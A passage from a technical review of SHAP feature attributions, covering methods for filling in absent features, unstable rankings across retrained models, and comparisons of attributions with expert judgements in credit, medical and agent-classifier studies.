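| Nearest neighbours | Copies them from training rows, giving more weight to rows with similar known values | Enough similar rows exist, and the distance measure captures what matters |
| Gaussian model | Draws them from a normal distribution fitted to the means and covariances | The features are jointly normal, so their relationships are linear |
| Gaussian copula | Does the same after rescaling each column to a normal shape | Columns can have any shape, but the dependence between them is still Gaussian |
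| Decision trees | Draws them from training rows in the same leaf of a tree that splits on the known features | Rows in the same leaf are interchangeable |
| Generative network | Draws them from a neural network trained to fill in hidden values | The network has learned every conditional distribution |
| Regression | Fills in nothing, and predicts the classifier's score from the known features | The second model predicts the score well |
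| Manifold filter | Restricts the filled-in rows to a region near the real data | The estimated boundary of that region is accurate |
| Relational rules | Allows only rows that obey known rules, such as one column determining another | The rules are true and cover the important cases |
| Causal model | Lets a change in one feature alter the features that depend on it | The causal relationships among the features are known |

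The assumptions can fail badly. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the first two columns are independent normal variables with mean zero, and the third is their product, which is uncorrelated with either. A Gaussian model captures only the correlations, so it treats all three columns as independent and produces the same kind of impossible rows as the marginal form. The copula fails in the same way. Nearest neighbours do better, but the perturbed row still combines the explained row's first two values with a neighbour's third, so the third value is only approximately the product of the first two.

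Regression avoids impossible rows because the classifier scores only real ones. However, the attributions also depend on the regression model, which may introduce its own errors.

Frye and colleagues proposed a way to compare these methods without knowing the true attributions. For each method, they average the squared difference between a row's full score and the estimated value of each coalition. The true conditional values give the lowest possible error, which is above zero because a few features do not fully determine the score. On the drug data, where they could count the conditional distributions directly, this minimum was 0.0436. Regression reached 0.0441, a generative network 0.0536 and the marginal form 0.0634.

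Jullum and colleagues note that this criterion can only rank methods, since the best possible result is usually unknown. It also evaluates the coalition values, whose errors may cancel in the attributions. Because it measures closeness to the conditional form, it cannot show whether that form is right.

Causal models are an alternative to both forms. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) divides a feature's effect on the prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. This can distinguish a feature that the classifier uses from one that matters only because it influences others. The related *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the order in which features are added, but not the values that replace absent ones.

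### Enforcing known rules

Many tables come from databases with rules that an analyst can read directly instead of estimating. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses such rules to restrict perturbed rows. In its main example, a lender's table has columns for age and life stage (young, middle or older), and age determines life stage. To explain why a 35-year-old was rejected, KernelSHAP used some rows in which a 35-year-old was "older". It ranked life stage first, with an attribution of 0.23. When the rule was enforced, life stage had an attribution of zero and age ranked first.

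They then tested the method on an artificial model whose score depends only on whether a person is over 50, except that impossible combinations of age and life stage add an arbitrary amount. These are the shares of coalitions that broke the rule:

| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
| Manifold filter | 5.1% |
| Estimated conditional distribution | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

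Only RelShap always ranked age above life stage. As the arbitrary amount grew, KernelSHAP increasingly put life stage first. The other two methods were less sensitive to the amount, but still put life stage first for a substantial share of people. The test shows that a few impossible rows can matter if the model behaves erratically on them. However, the model was designed to do so only on rows that break the rule, which guarantees an advantage for a method that enforces the rule exactly. The test does not show how often real classifiers behave like this.

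On nine datasets (five ordinary machine-learning tables and four relational), the average share of coalitions that broke a rule ranged from 64% to 93%, depending on the estimator and the set of rules. With the basic rules enforced, the top three features changed by an average Jaccard distance of 0.45, where 0 means the same three features, 0.5 means one was replaced, and 1 means no overlap. But that average was only about 0.06 above the middle of the range expected from random changes to the rankings. The correct attributions are also unknown, so a changed ranking is not necessarily a better one.

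The RelShap paper presents the method as independent of the choice between the marginal and conditional forms, but strict rules can turn one into the other. In the three-feature example, each column determines the other two, so once $c$ is known, the only permitted row is (1,1,1). RelShap would give each feature 0.133, including the unused $c$.

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich also warn that rules inferred from small datasets can be false. This would be especially likely with TabAgent's prose fields. A progress summary is probably unique to one decision, so automatic rule discovery would treat it as determining every other field that describes the situation. If the same is true of the other prose fields, they would all receive equal attributions and could not be ranked. A language model could write alternative summaries that fit a given Next Action, but the attributions would then depend on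 which summaries that model is likely to write.

### Grading the methods against exact answers

In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) generated artificial movement data from known distributions, so they could calculate the correct marginal and conditional Shapley values for each trained classifier. They then compared each method with the form it was meant to estimate. The table gives the errors when features are grouped into time windows. The error is one minus the correlation with the correct attributions, so 0 is perfect.

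| Filling method | Form | Gaussian data | Skeleton-like data | Heavy-tailed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from other sequences | Marginal | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian model | Conditional | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Generative network (autoencoder) | Conditional | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Generative network (flow matching) | Conditional | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Draws from the true distribution | Conditional | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

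One generative network was the most accurate method, but another was about as bad as copying, so using a generative network does not guarantee accurate conditional values. The better network also lost its advantage with finer groups, each covering one joint in one window, where its errors were 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, against 0.19, 0.22 and 0.24 for copying.

Surprisingly, the autoencoder did better than draws from the true distribution, probably because the benchmark runs the classifier once on the average of five filled-in inputs and computes its correct answers from the exact average. A network whose draws vary too little can then do better than one that reproduces the real variation. KernelSHAP normally averages the classifier's outputs instead of its inputs, so the results may not carry over to ordinary tables, especially for classifiers built from decision trees.

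The benchmark also measures how much the choice of target matters. On data centred on zero, filling absent features with zeros gives exactly the marginal answer that the benchmark uses. On the Gaussian data, Papillon and colleagues found that this method had an error of 0.00 against the marginal answer and a mediocre 0.25 against the conditional one. Comparisons that grade every method against the conditional answer therefore penalise methods that are meant to estimate something else.

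How the analyst grouped the features often mattered more than how the method filled them in. In data that imitated the regular rhythm of walking, each time window determined the others, so the conditional form gave every window about the same attribution, as it did for $a$, $b$ and $c$. On one such dataset, the autoencoder's error fell from 0.87 to 0.22 when Papillon and colleagues grouped the data by joint instead of by time window.

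Grouping features can also remove the need to choose between the two forms. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are treated as a single player, that player receives 0.4 under either value function and for either classifier, and KernelSHAP builds no impossible rows. Aas and colleagues likewise propose summing the Shapley values of dependent features and explaining the prediction by group. TabAgent's prose fields could form one such group. Its attribution would show how much the classifier's score depends on the agent's commentary as a whole, but not whether Next Action matters more than the progress summary. Some impossible rows would remain, because the commentary also has to fit the application and the step number.

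## Correlated features and rankings that change when the model is retrained

Closely related features, such as TabAgent's prose fields, may change order each time someone trains the classifier.

The spam filter counts links. Every real message has as many underlined phrases as links, so a filter that counted underlined phrases instead would give each message the same score. The training data do not favour either filter, so random details of training determine which one is learned. If retraining with a new random seed produces the other filter, accuracy stays the same, but the marginal Shapley values of the two features swap.

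This filter uses the link count, but filters trained in this way can use either of the two counts, perhaps each half the time. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) calls an account of what one model uses a model-level explanation, and an account of what models trained in the same way tend to use a population-level explanation. Someone auditing a deployed filter needs the model-level explanation, while someone deciding which features to collect in future needs the population-level one.

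### How boosting comes to favour one of two similar features

In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the earlier ones. If features A and B carry the same signal, the first tree needs only one of them, and chance in the sampling can decide which. A tree that splits on A also removes part of the signal that B could have explained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this gives A an advantage that grows over hundreds of trees, which they call first-mover bias.

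Their worked example replaces trees with regressions on one feature at a time. The outcome is A plus noise, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The first step fits A and adds a fraction $\eta$ of the fit to the model, which leaves $(1-\eta)A$ plus noise. The gains from using each feature in the next step are

$$\text{gain}(A) = (1-\eta)^2, \qquad \text{gain}(B) = \rho^2(1-\eta)^2.$$

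The second step therefore chooses A again. But A's gain was already larger by the same factor, $1/\rho^2$, before the first step, because A determines the outcome and B is only correlated with A. If the outcome depends equally on both, choosing A makes B the better choice for the next step. For example, with $\rho = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.1$ and an outcome of $(A+B)/2$ plus noise, the gains after a first step on A are 0.731 for A and 0.747 for B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that regressions would alternate between the features in this case. They attribute the bias in real boosting to properties of trees, such as splitting at thresholds and choosing from a random subset of columns.

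The better evidence is a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with five equally important features, correlated at 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the top feature's share of the group's importance rose steadily. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the attributions, the share stayed flat.

They also compared rankings across 50 runs of each method. At a feature correlation of 0.9, the average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.938 for one very large model of about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model, and 0.977 for an average over 30 models that differed only in their seeds. First-mover bias is probably only part of the reason the large model's rankings were the least consistent, because they were also the least consistent when the features were uncorrelated, and the large model predicted less accurately.

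### Why no ranking can meet all three conditions

The impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues concerns three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

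The theorem assumes that, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce a model $f$ in which $j$ has the larger attribution and a model $f'$ in which $k$ does. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Either order contradicts the attributions in one of the models, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to every model.

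Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that verifies each logical step. The theorem assumes only that models like $f$ and $f'$ exist.

Under these definitions, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, because a ranking faithful to $f$ must place $j$ above $k$ and one faithful to $f'$ must place $k$ above $j$. Completeness matters if a faithful ranking only has to avoid contradicting the model, because a ranking that ties $j$ and $k$ contradicts neither $f$ nor $f'$ and can therefore be both faithful and stable.

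For models like $f$ and $f'$ to exist, the two features must be about equally important as well as correlated. In data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and their ranking never became unstable.

### How often the order changes

The flip rate measures how often retrained models rank two features in a different order. It reaches 50% when the order is random. Caraker and colleagues used XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, to train 20 models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. Among datasets with 20 or more features, the share was 93%.

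The survey counted a dataset toward the 68% if one pair of features anywhere in the ranking was unstable, and a table with many columns has many pairs. The result therefore does not show that the most important feature changed in 68% of datasets, although the paper's introduction describes it that way.

In a well-known breast-cancer dataset, the most unstable pair of features is the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei in a sample. Their correlation is 0.98, and their order had a flip rate of 48% across 50 models. In this test, each seed also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. With both sets fixed, the share of all 435 feature pairs with flip rates above 10% fell from 37% to 23%. When the sets varied, CatBoost, which TabAgent uses, had 160 unstable pairs and XGBoost had 162.

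Small changes in the data can also reorder the features. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when only the seed changed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that changing a neural network's random starting weights tended to alter attributions more than changing other random parts of training, such as the order of the examples.

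Hwang and colleagues warn that rerunning a whole analysis mixes differences between models with sampling noise in the explanations. Caraker and colleagues measured the two separately for neural networks explained with KernelSHAP. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of the pairs in the breast-cancer data were unstable. When they kept one network and changed only the background rows, 11% were unstable with 50 rows and 4% with 200. Retraining therefore caused most of the disagreement.

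Features in the middle of a ranking tend to move most when the model is retrained. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports feature rankings from 100 models of credit-card default. The highest- and lowest-ranked features stayed in place, while those in between often moved.

### Disagreement between kinds of model

Switching to another kind of model can change the ranking even more. In *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026) trained 21 models to predict fibre diameter from four settings, using data from 96 experiments in which an electric field drew a polymer solution into fine fibres. The models came from five families, including linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks.

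| Setting | Average rank | Standard deviation of rank |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the solution | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Distance to the collector | 3.10 | 0.53 |
| Flow rate | 2.90 | 0.92 |
| Voltage | 3.00 | 0.93 |

Concentration ranked first in every model, which fits the physics, because a more concentrated solution is thicker and resists stretching. The figures for the other settings imply that flow rate came second in ten models and last in eight, while voltage came second in nine and last in nine. A researcher with only one of these models could have decided either to investigate flow rate next or to ignore it, depending on the model.

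In the study by Mahdian and colleagues, the models agreed that concentration was the most important setting, but on average they agreed no better than chance on the order of the other three. The average Spearman correlation between models was 0.584, which the paper describes as moderate agreement. The expected correlation would be 0.6 if every model put concentration first and ordered the other settings at random. Correlated features may not be the main reason for the disagreement, since the data came from a designed experiment that varied all four settings. The models also differed in accuracy, with the neural networks among the weaker ones.

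Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, compared six models that predict whether a medical shipment travels by air or by land and sea. The models had similar average accuracy, from 83.3% to 86.8%. Destination country accounted for much of the attribution in the linear model and two small neural networks, while quantity, price and weight mattered more in the tree ensembles and a larger network. Correlations between the models' full rankings of 47 features were 0.83 or higher, because most features hardly mattered in any model. But the models' top-five sets shared only about three features on average, an overlap of 0.44 on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

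The two versions of *TabAgent* agree unusually well by this standard, since they list the same six leading features for a neural network and for CatBoost.

### Averaging over many models

To estimate what models trained in the same way tend to use, an analyst can train many and average each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. Caraker and colleagues suggest about 25 models, with ties for features that the average cannot separate. For two features, let $\bar d$ be the average difference in importance across $M$ models and $s$ the standard deviation of that difference. The features are tied if

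$$Z = \frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}} < 1.96.$$

In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 19% to 4%. More similar features need more models. If $\Delta$ is the true average difference and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across models, getting the order of the averages right 95% of the time takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, this is about 120 models, and averaging over 25 reduced their flip rate only from 45% to 30%. Caraker and colleagues report a flip rate of zero when averaging over 50 models, but they trained only 50, so they could compute only one such average.

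A pair of features that passes the test can still have the opposite order in many individual models. With 25 models and normally distributed differences, a pair with $Z$ just above 1.96 would have the opposite order in about 35% of them. It is therefore useful to report how many models give each order alongside the average.

The gains from averaging depend on the data. In the breast-cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found an average correlation between runs of 0.376 for single tuned models and 0.862 for averages over models with different seeds. Their own method, DASH, reached 0.925 by also varying the training settings and selecting models that use different features. Single models did worse partly because tuning could select different settings in each run. On Californian house prices, single models reached 0.969, and DASH raised this only to 0.978.

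*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) recommends combining the models' predictions and explaining the combined model, rather than averaging the importance scores of separate models. In its tests, explaining the combined model gave more consistent rankings across folds. Shapley values are linear in the model's output, so the two approaches give the same signed values if the combined model averages the models' outputs and all the models use the same background rows. The approaches can differ for mean absolute SHAP values and for measures based on prediction error.

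Shapley values averaged across retrained models may not describe any model that someone could deploy. If half the retrained spam filters count links and the other half count underlined phrases, the two features tie in the average, even though no filter uses both.

Changes in feature rankings can alter the reason given for an individual decision. In a loan simulation by Caraker and colleagues, the main reason given to 43% of refused applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging across models made the reasons consistent, but an applicant needs to know why the lender's own model refused the loan.

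Averaging can also give more credit to a feature that is only correlated with a relevant one. Caraker and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on one feature and not on a second, which had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The second feature received 6.8% of the credit in single models, 7.4% after averaging over seeds and 8.9% with DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, its share under DASH was 17%. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the deployed model's own ranking alongside the average.

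### Grouping features that stand in for each other

Grouping similar features avoids an arbitrary choice between them without averaging over models. Links and underlined phrases together receive the same attribution in either version of the spam filter, so the group's importance doesn't change with retraining, even though the two features swap places in the ranking. The group's attribution also describes the deployed filter correctly, since that filter uses the group.

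A group's score depends on how the analyst combines its members' SHAP values. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting groups of medical features, averages the members' mean absolute SHAP values. If links score 0.25 and underlined phrases score zero, the group gets 0.125, and adding another copy that the classifier doesn't use would lower the score further. Summing the signed SHAP values in each row, then averaging the absolute values of those sums, would keep the group at 0.25.

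The Owen value, which *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends for related features, divides the payoff between groups of features and then within each group, so each feature keeps its own attribution. The conditional form gave $a$, $b$ and $c$ an attribution of 0.133 each when any one of them revealed the others. If $a$ and $b$ form one group and $c$ another, the Owen value gives each group 0.2, so $a$ and $b$ get 0.1 each and $c$ gets 0.2. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, caution that the results depend heavily on how the analyst defines the groups.

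The Owen value does not make the order of features within a group stable. With the marginal form, it would still give all the credit to links in one spam filter and to underlined phrases in the other. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the group's total with the estimated flip rate of its members, and describing the members as interchangeable.

### What an average over five folds can hide

Cross-validation also averages over models, but over only five of them. Suppose the spam filter has one more feature, whether the sender is new, and the five classifiers give these mean absolute SHAP values:

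| Feature | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sender | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Links | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Underlined phrases | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The average ranks the new sender first, although none of the five classifiers does. It also makes the classifiers appear to use links and underlined phrases together, when each uses only one. Listing every feature's rank in every fold would show both problems. Some of the features that Bouke and colleagues designed swapped ranks in this way.

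TabAgent's prose fields could do the same, because several describe the same situation in different words. Levy and colleagues fixed their random seeds, but each of the five classifiers trained on a different set of tasks. Results for each fold would show whether Next Action ranked above the progress summary in all five classifiers or only on average.

Even agreement across all five folds is limited evidence about the order of two features. If the order were random and independent in each fold, all five classifiers would agree one time in 16, and the overlap between their training sets makes agreement more likely. Training several classifiers with different seeds in each fold would provide more comparisons and show how much of the disagreement comes from the seed and how much from the training tasks.

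## Comparing attributions with expert judgements of usefulness

SHAP measures which features a classifier uses, while experts judge which features are useful. Attributions can therefore be correct without matching the experts' judgements, and a match does not prove them correct. How strongly a match supports the attributions depends on how researchers collected the judgements and how close a match chance alone would produce.

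### Collecting the judgements

The simplest method is to ask experts to rank the features by importance. A ranking forces them to choose between features, but doesn't show how much more important one is than another. Ratings on a five-point scale are quicker to give, although experts may rate nearly everything 4 or 5. Experts can also flag features, such as those that surprise them.

Another method is to have experts distribute points. In *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts*, El-Qadi, Trocan and colleagues (2021) asked four credit-risk analysts to each divide 100 points among the variables of a boosted-tree model that predicts whether a company will go out of business within a year. They then added up the points to get a ranking they could compare with SHAP. Points show how much more one variable matters than another, but the totals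 hide disagreement, since a variable that gets 25 points from every analyst ties with one that gets 100 from a single analyst.

Expert ratings also depend on how the question is worded. El-Qadi and colleagues asked what is most important for rating a company, which is not quite the same as asking what predicts whether it will fail within a year. Experts may also judge each feature on its own. In the spam example, an expert could reasonably rate links and underlined phrases equally high because each predicts spam by itself, even though the filter uses only links.

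Some researchers ask experts about the explanations instead of the features. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP explanations on seven items, with average scores from 3.60 to 4.60. Such ratings measure whether clinicians find an explanation understandable and plausible, but not whether they would have chosen the same features without seeing it.

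### Measuring agreement

Suppose a spam filter relies heavily on the hour of arrival, and three experts and SHAP each rank the same four of its features.

| Feature | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Sum of expert ranks | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sender | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Links | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Underlined phrases | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Arrival at night | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 1 |

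Kendall's $W$ measures how well several rankings agree. For $m$ experts and $n$ features without ties,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{j}(R_j-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

where $R_j$ is the sum of the ranks that feature $j$ received and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums. If the experts agree, some sums are very low and others very high. Here the average is 7.5 and the squared differences add up to 37, out of a possible 45, so $W$ is 0.82. Identical rankings give 1. Random rankings give $1/m$ on average, which is 0.33 for three experts.

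Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on categories, such as "useful" and "not useful":

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

$\bar P$ is the share of expert pairs that give a feature the same label, averaged over the features. $P_e$ is the share expected if the experts assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Suppose all three experts label new sender and links useful, all three label arrival at night not useful, and two of the three label underlined phrases useful. Then $\bar P$ is 0.83. Eight of the twelve labels are "useful", so $P_e$ is $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 0.56$, and kappa is about 0.63.

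Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$. The experts' combined order is new sender, links, underlined phrases, arrival at night. SHAP moves the first and last of these by three places each, so the correlation between experts and SHAP is −0.8.

These experts agree closely with each other but disagree almost completely with the filter. $W$ and kappa use only the experts' answers, so replacing the filter with any other classifier would not change either value.

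Features that hardly matter can raise a correlation over a long list, as they did in the comparison of freight models, but they can also lower it. When Balfaqih and Arief retrained the same tree ensemble with new random seeds, the average correlation was only 0.76 to 0.79, because features with attributions near zero kept changing rank. It therefore helps to measure agreement on the top features separately. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023), a study of models built on medical records, uses feature agreement (the share of features that two top lists have in common) and rank agreement (the share in the same position). For the top two spam features, both are 0.5, because the lists share only links, which come second in each.

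### TabAgent's expert study

Levy and colleagues recruited three annotators with two to four years of experience with agent systems. They studied a sample of the agent's runs in the five applications and the feature cards made from those runs. For each application, they ranked 15 to 25 features by importance for shortlisting, with ties allowed, and rated each feature's usefulness from 1 to 5. They also flagged any feature they would not have listed beforehand as "previously overlooked". The annotators did not discuss their answers.

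| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $W$ for the rankings | 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Fleiss' kappa for "useful" (a rating of 4 or 5) | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| Features rated 4 or 5 | 86% | not reported |
| Median rating | 5 | not reported |

The annotators agreed well. Ignoring ties, a $W$ of 0.76 among three people means that the average Spearman correlation between pairs was $(3 \times 0.76 - 1)/2 = 0.64$. If 86% of the individual labels were "useful", a kappa of 0.81 means that two annotators gave the same label about 95% of the time. Levy and colleagues also compared $W$ with 10,000 random permutations and found a probability below 0.0001 that random rankings would agree this closely. The annotators are therefore very unlikely to have ranked at random, but this test does not evaluate the classifier.

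Levy and colleagues conclude that these judgements and the SHAP attributions "align", but they report no coefficient for the agreement between the two. Both $W$ and kappa measure agreement among the annotators, and the account of the study doesn't list the ratings of the six leading SHAP features.

Even if all six features received a 4 or 5, this would be weak evidence, because a random ranking would do as well more than a third of the time. If each feature has an 86% chance of being useful, six features picked at random are all useful with probability $0.86^6$, or about 40%. If the six are drawn without repeats from a list of 21, of which 18 are useful, the probability is 34%.

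The share of useful features was so high partly because the pipeline had filtered the candidates before the annotators saw them. A panel of language models scored the candidates, and the pipeline kept only those the panel scored as relevant to the decision. This is a sensible way to build a classifier, but it removed most of the features that the experts could have rejected. The median expert rating was 5, so the ratings barely distinguish the features that remain.

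The rankings contain more information, and Levy and colleagues could have calculated a Spearman correlation between them and SHAP for each application. They would first have had to match the two lists, because the annotators ranked 15 to 25 features per application and the SHAP findings cover only ten. The SHAP percentages are also averages over all five applications, whereas the annotators ranked each application's features separately.

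Levy and colleagues are more cautious about the expert study. They describe it as a validation of relevance based on a modest number of runs, and they expect the conclusions to change in new domains.

### Clinicians and models

Kumar, Rauch and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fusion Nexus*, trained a neural network on the records of 3,382 kidney transplants to predict three outcomes. A clinician with more than 20 years of experience independently rated how relevant each feature was to each outcome. The Spearman correlations between these ratings and the features' mean absolute SHAP values were 0.62 for loss of the transplanted kidney, 0.54 for rejection and 0.42 for death.

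Creatinine and eGFR, two measures of kidney function, had the largest attributions for kidney loss, and the clinician also considered them relevant. The most notable disagreement was over leukocyte count. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agreement was worst for death because death has many causes and their data mainly describe the kidneys.

The correlations are imprecise because the model has only 26 features apart from the clinical notes it also reads. If all 26 entered the comparison and we treat them as independent observations, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.8 for kidney loss and 0.04 to 0.7 for death. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the kidney loss correlation, but the interval for death barely excludes zero. The notes improved the predictions for all three outcomes, but Kumar and colleagues describe the contribution of particular pieces of text as opaque,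 so the clinician's ratings leave out part of what the model uses. With only one clinician, we also cannot tell whether 0.42 is low, because a second clinician might have agreed with the first no better than the model did.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, trained a random forest on 8,464 hospital admissions to predict which children would need intensive care within 24 hours. Three paediatricians rated the features on a five-point scale, and Liu and colleagues compared the ten features with the highest average ratings to the ten with the largest SHAP values.

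Three features appeared in both lists: cardiovascular disease, neuropsychological disease and lowest systolic blood pressure. Liu and colleagues present this as support for the model's explainability. But the model had up to 41 features, and two random lists of ten from 41 share 2.4 features on average, and three or more about 46% of the time. Liu and colleagues also don't state whether the paediatricians had seen the SHAP ranking before giving their ratings.

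*Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share of matches. The study used the records of 29 patients with APDS, a rare genetic immune disorder, and 193 controls. Software extracted 2,563 symptoms and other findings from the clinical notes. The model is a form of logistic regression whose coefficients are Shapley-type measures, so it doesn't need KernelSHAP. A clinical expert reviewed the 20 findings that contributed most to a diagnosis and confirmed 18 as signs of APDS.

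This expert judged a list that the model had already produced. Nobody asked the expert which 20 of the 2,563 findings they would have chosen, or how many of the others they would also have accepted. Orphanet, a database of rare diseases that existed before the study, gives a stricter test, and it lists only 13 of the 20 findings under APDS. The five others the expert accepted, such as bronchitis and a low lymphocyte count, may well be correct, but the expert considered them after the model had proposed them.

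### What a match or mismatch can mean

| | Experts consider it useful | Experts do not consider it useful |
|---|---|---|
| **High attribution** | The model learned the relationship that experts know, or it uses the feature in another way | The model learned a chance pattern or a quirk of the records, or the experts overlooked a real signal |
| **Low attribution** | Another feature carries the same information, the feature is rare, the model missed it, or the experts are wrong | The feature is irrelevant, or both the model and the experts missed it |

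When a feature has high attribution and experts consider it useful, the model may still use it differently from how the experts would. Alsaidi and colleagues found that pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and allergy counted against a diagnosis of APDS, although their expert associates both with the disease. They think this is because the controls often had these conditions too. In a ranking by mean absolute SHAP, both would have looked like matches with the expert's judgement, because the ranking ignores the sign.

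An expert's judgements can also match the attributions because both reflect general knowledge of the subject. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave language models only the names of features and a description of what to predict, and asked for importance scores. The language models had access to neither the data nor the trained classifier, but their scores still correlated with mean absolute SHAP values from boosted-tree models, and the correlation generally increased with the size of the language model. Blood pressure, for example, is a good guess for predicting heart failure in almost any dataset. If an expert makes the same guess, the agreement shows that the classifier is typical of its field, but not that the attributions have captured anything particular to that classifier.

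**High attribution, not considered useful.** An auditor looking for accidental rules, such as the spam filter's use of arrival at night, hopes to find this combination. For example, tetanus was among the APDS model's 20 leading findings, but none of the patients had it. The word came from notes about their vaccinations. The model had therefore learned something about what doctors write down, which could differ at another hospital.

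The pneumonia model may have a similar problem. Its top two features, lowest pulse and peak body temperature, were not in the paediatricians' top ten. Liu and colleagues used only measurements from before the transfer to intensive care, so children who moved early probably had fewer readings. Fewer readings tend to make the lowest pulse higher and the peak temperature lower. The data show both differences: the median lowest pulse was 136 in children who needed intensive care and 104 in the others, and the median peak temperature was 37.6°C against 38.4°C. The model could therefore be partly detecting how long each child had been observed. But the children in intensive care were also younger, which could explain their faster pulses, so testing this would require readings taken over the same length of time for every child.

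The experts can also be wrong. Several of TabAgent's annotators flagged features about the state of the agent's work that they would not have listed themselves. If they had written their lists before seeing the cards, these features would have looked like mistakes by the classifier. Experts on tool use may also be judging a different target, because the classifier learns to predict the source agent's choices, including its habits.

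When experts consider a feature useful but its attribution is low, the model may be relying on another feature instead. In the breast-cancer data that Caraker and colleagues used, two closely related measures of how indented the cell nuclei are swapped ranks in 42% of comparisons between retrained models. An expert who prefers one of these measures would agree with some of the models and disagree with others, even though the models might be equally accurate.

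Mean absolute SHAP also gives rare features low scores. Suppose a yes-or-no feature adds an amount $e$ to the score and is present in a share $p$ of both the explained and the background rows. Its attribution is $(1-p)e$ where it is present and $-pe$ where it is absent, so the mean absolute value is $2p(1-p)e$. A condition that affects 2% of patients and raises the score by 0.5 gets about 0.02. A sign present in half of all patients that raises the score by 0.1 gets 0.05. The common sign ranks higher, although the rare condition has five times the effect on a patient who has it. Experts who consider how serious a condition is will rank the rare condition higher, and neither ranking is wrong.

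The attributions and the expert match when a feature has low attribution and the expert doesn't consider it useful, but this kind of match is easy to achieve. Kumar and colleagues count their model and clinician as aligned on gender and blood group because both gave these features little importance. Adding more such features to a table would raise the overall correlation without showing that the model and the clinician agree on anything important.

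### Explanations invented afterwards

Experts can usually think of a reason for a surprising attribution. Paediatricians consider immunodeficiency and solid tumours serious risks for children with pneumonia, but both had very low importance in the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors keep these children out of intensive care by treating them early.

This is possible, but early treatment would have to cancel the additional risk almost exactly. If it more than cancelled the risk, the model would have learned to associate immunodeficiency with lower risk, and the attribution could be large. Rarity is another possible explanation. If children with and without immunodeficiency went to intensive care at similar rates, that would fit the theory about early treatment. A much higher rate among the few children with immunodeficiency would point to rarity.

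Alsaidi and colleagues also explain the two findings that their expert did not immediately recognise. They traced tetanus to vaccination records. For rhonchi, a rattling sound in the lungs, they reason that patients with APDS often have lung infections and that several patients in the study had such symptoms. Both explanations then count in favour of the model's interpretability. If researchers accept expected features without question and explain unexpected ones until they seem reasonable, no ranking can fail the comparison. The explanation for tetanus should arguably have counted against the model, since a vaccination record is not a symptom.

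### Confidence without better decisions

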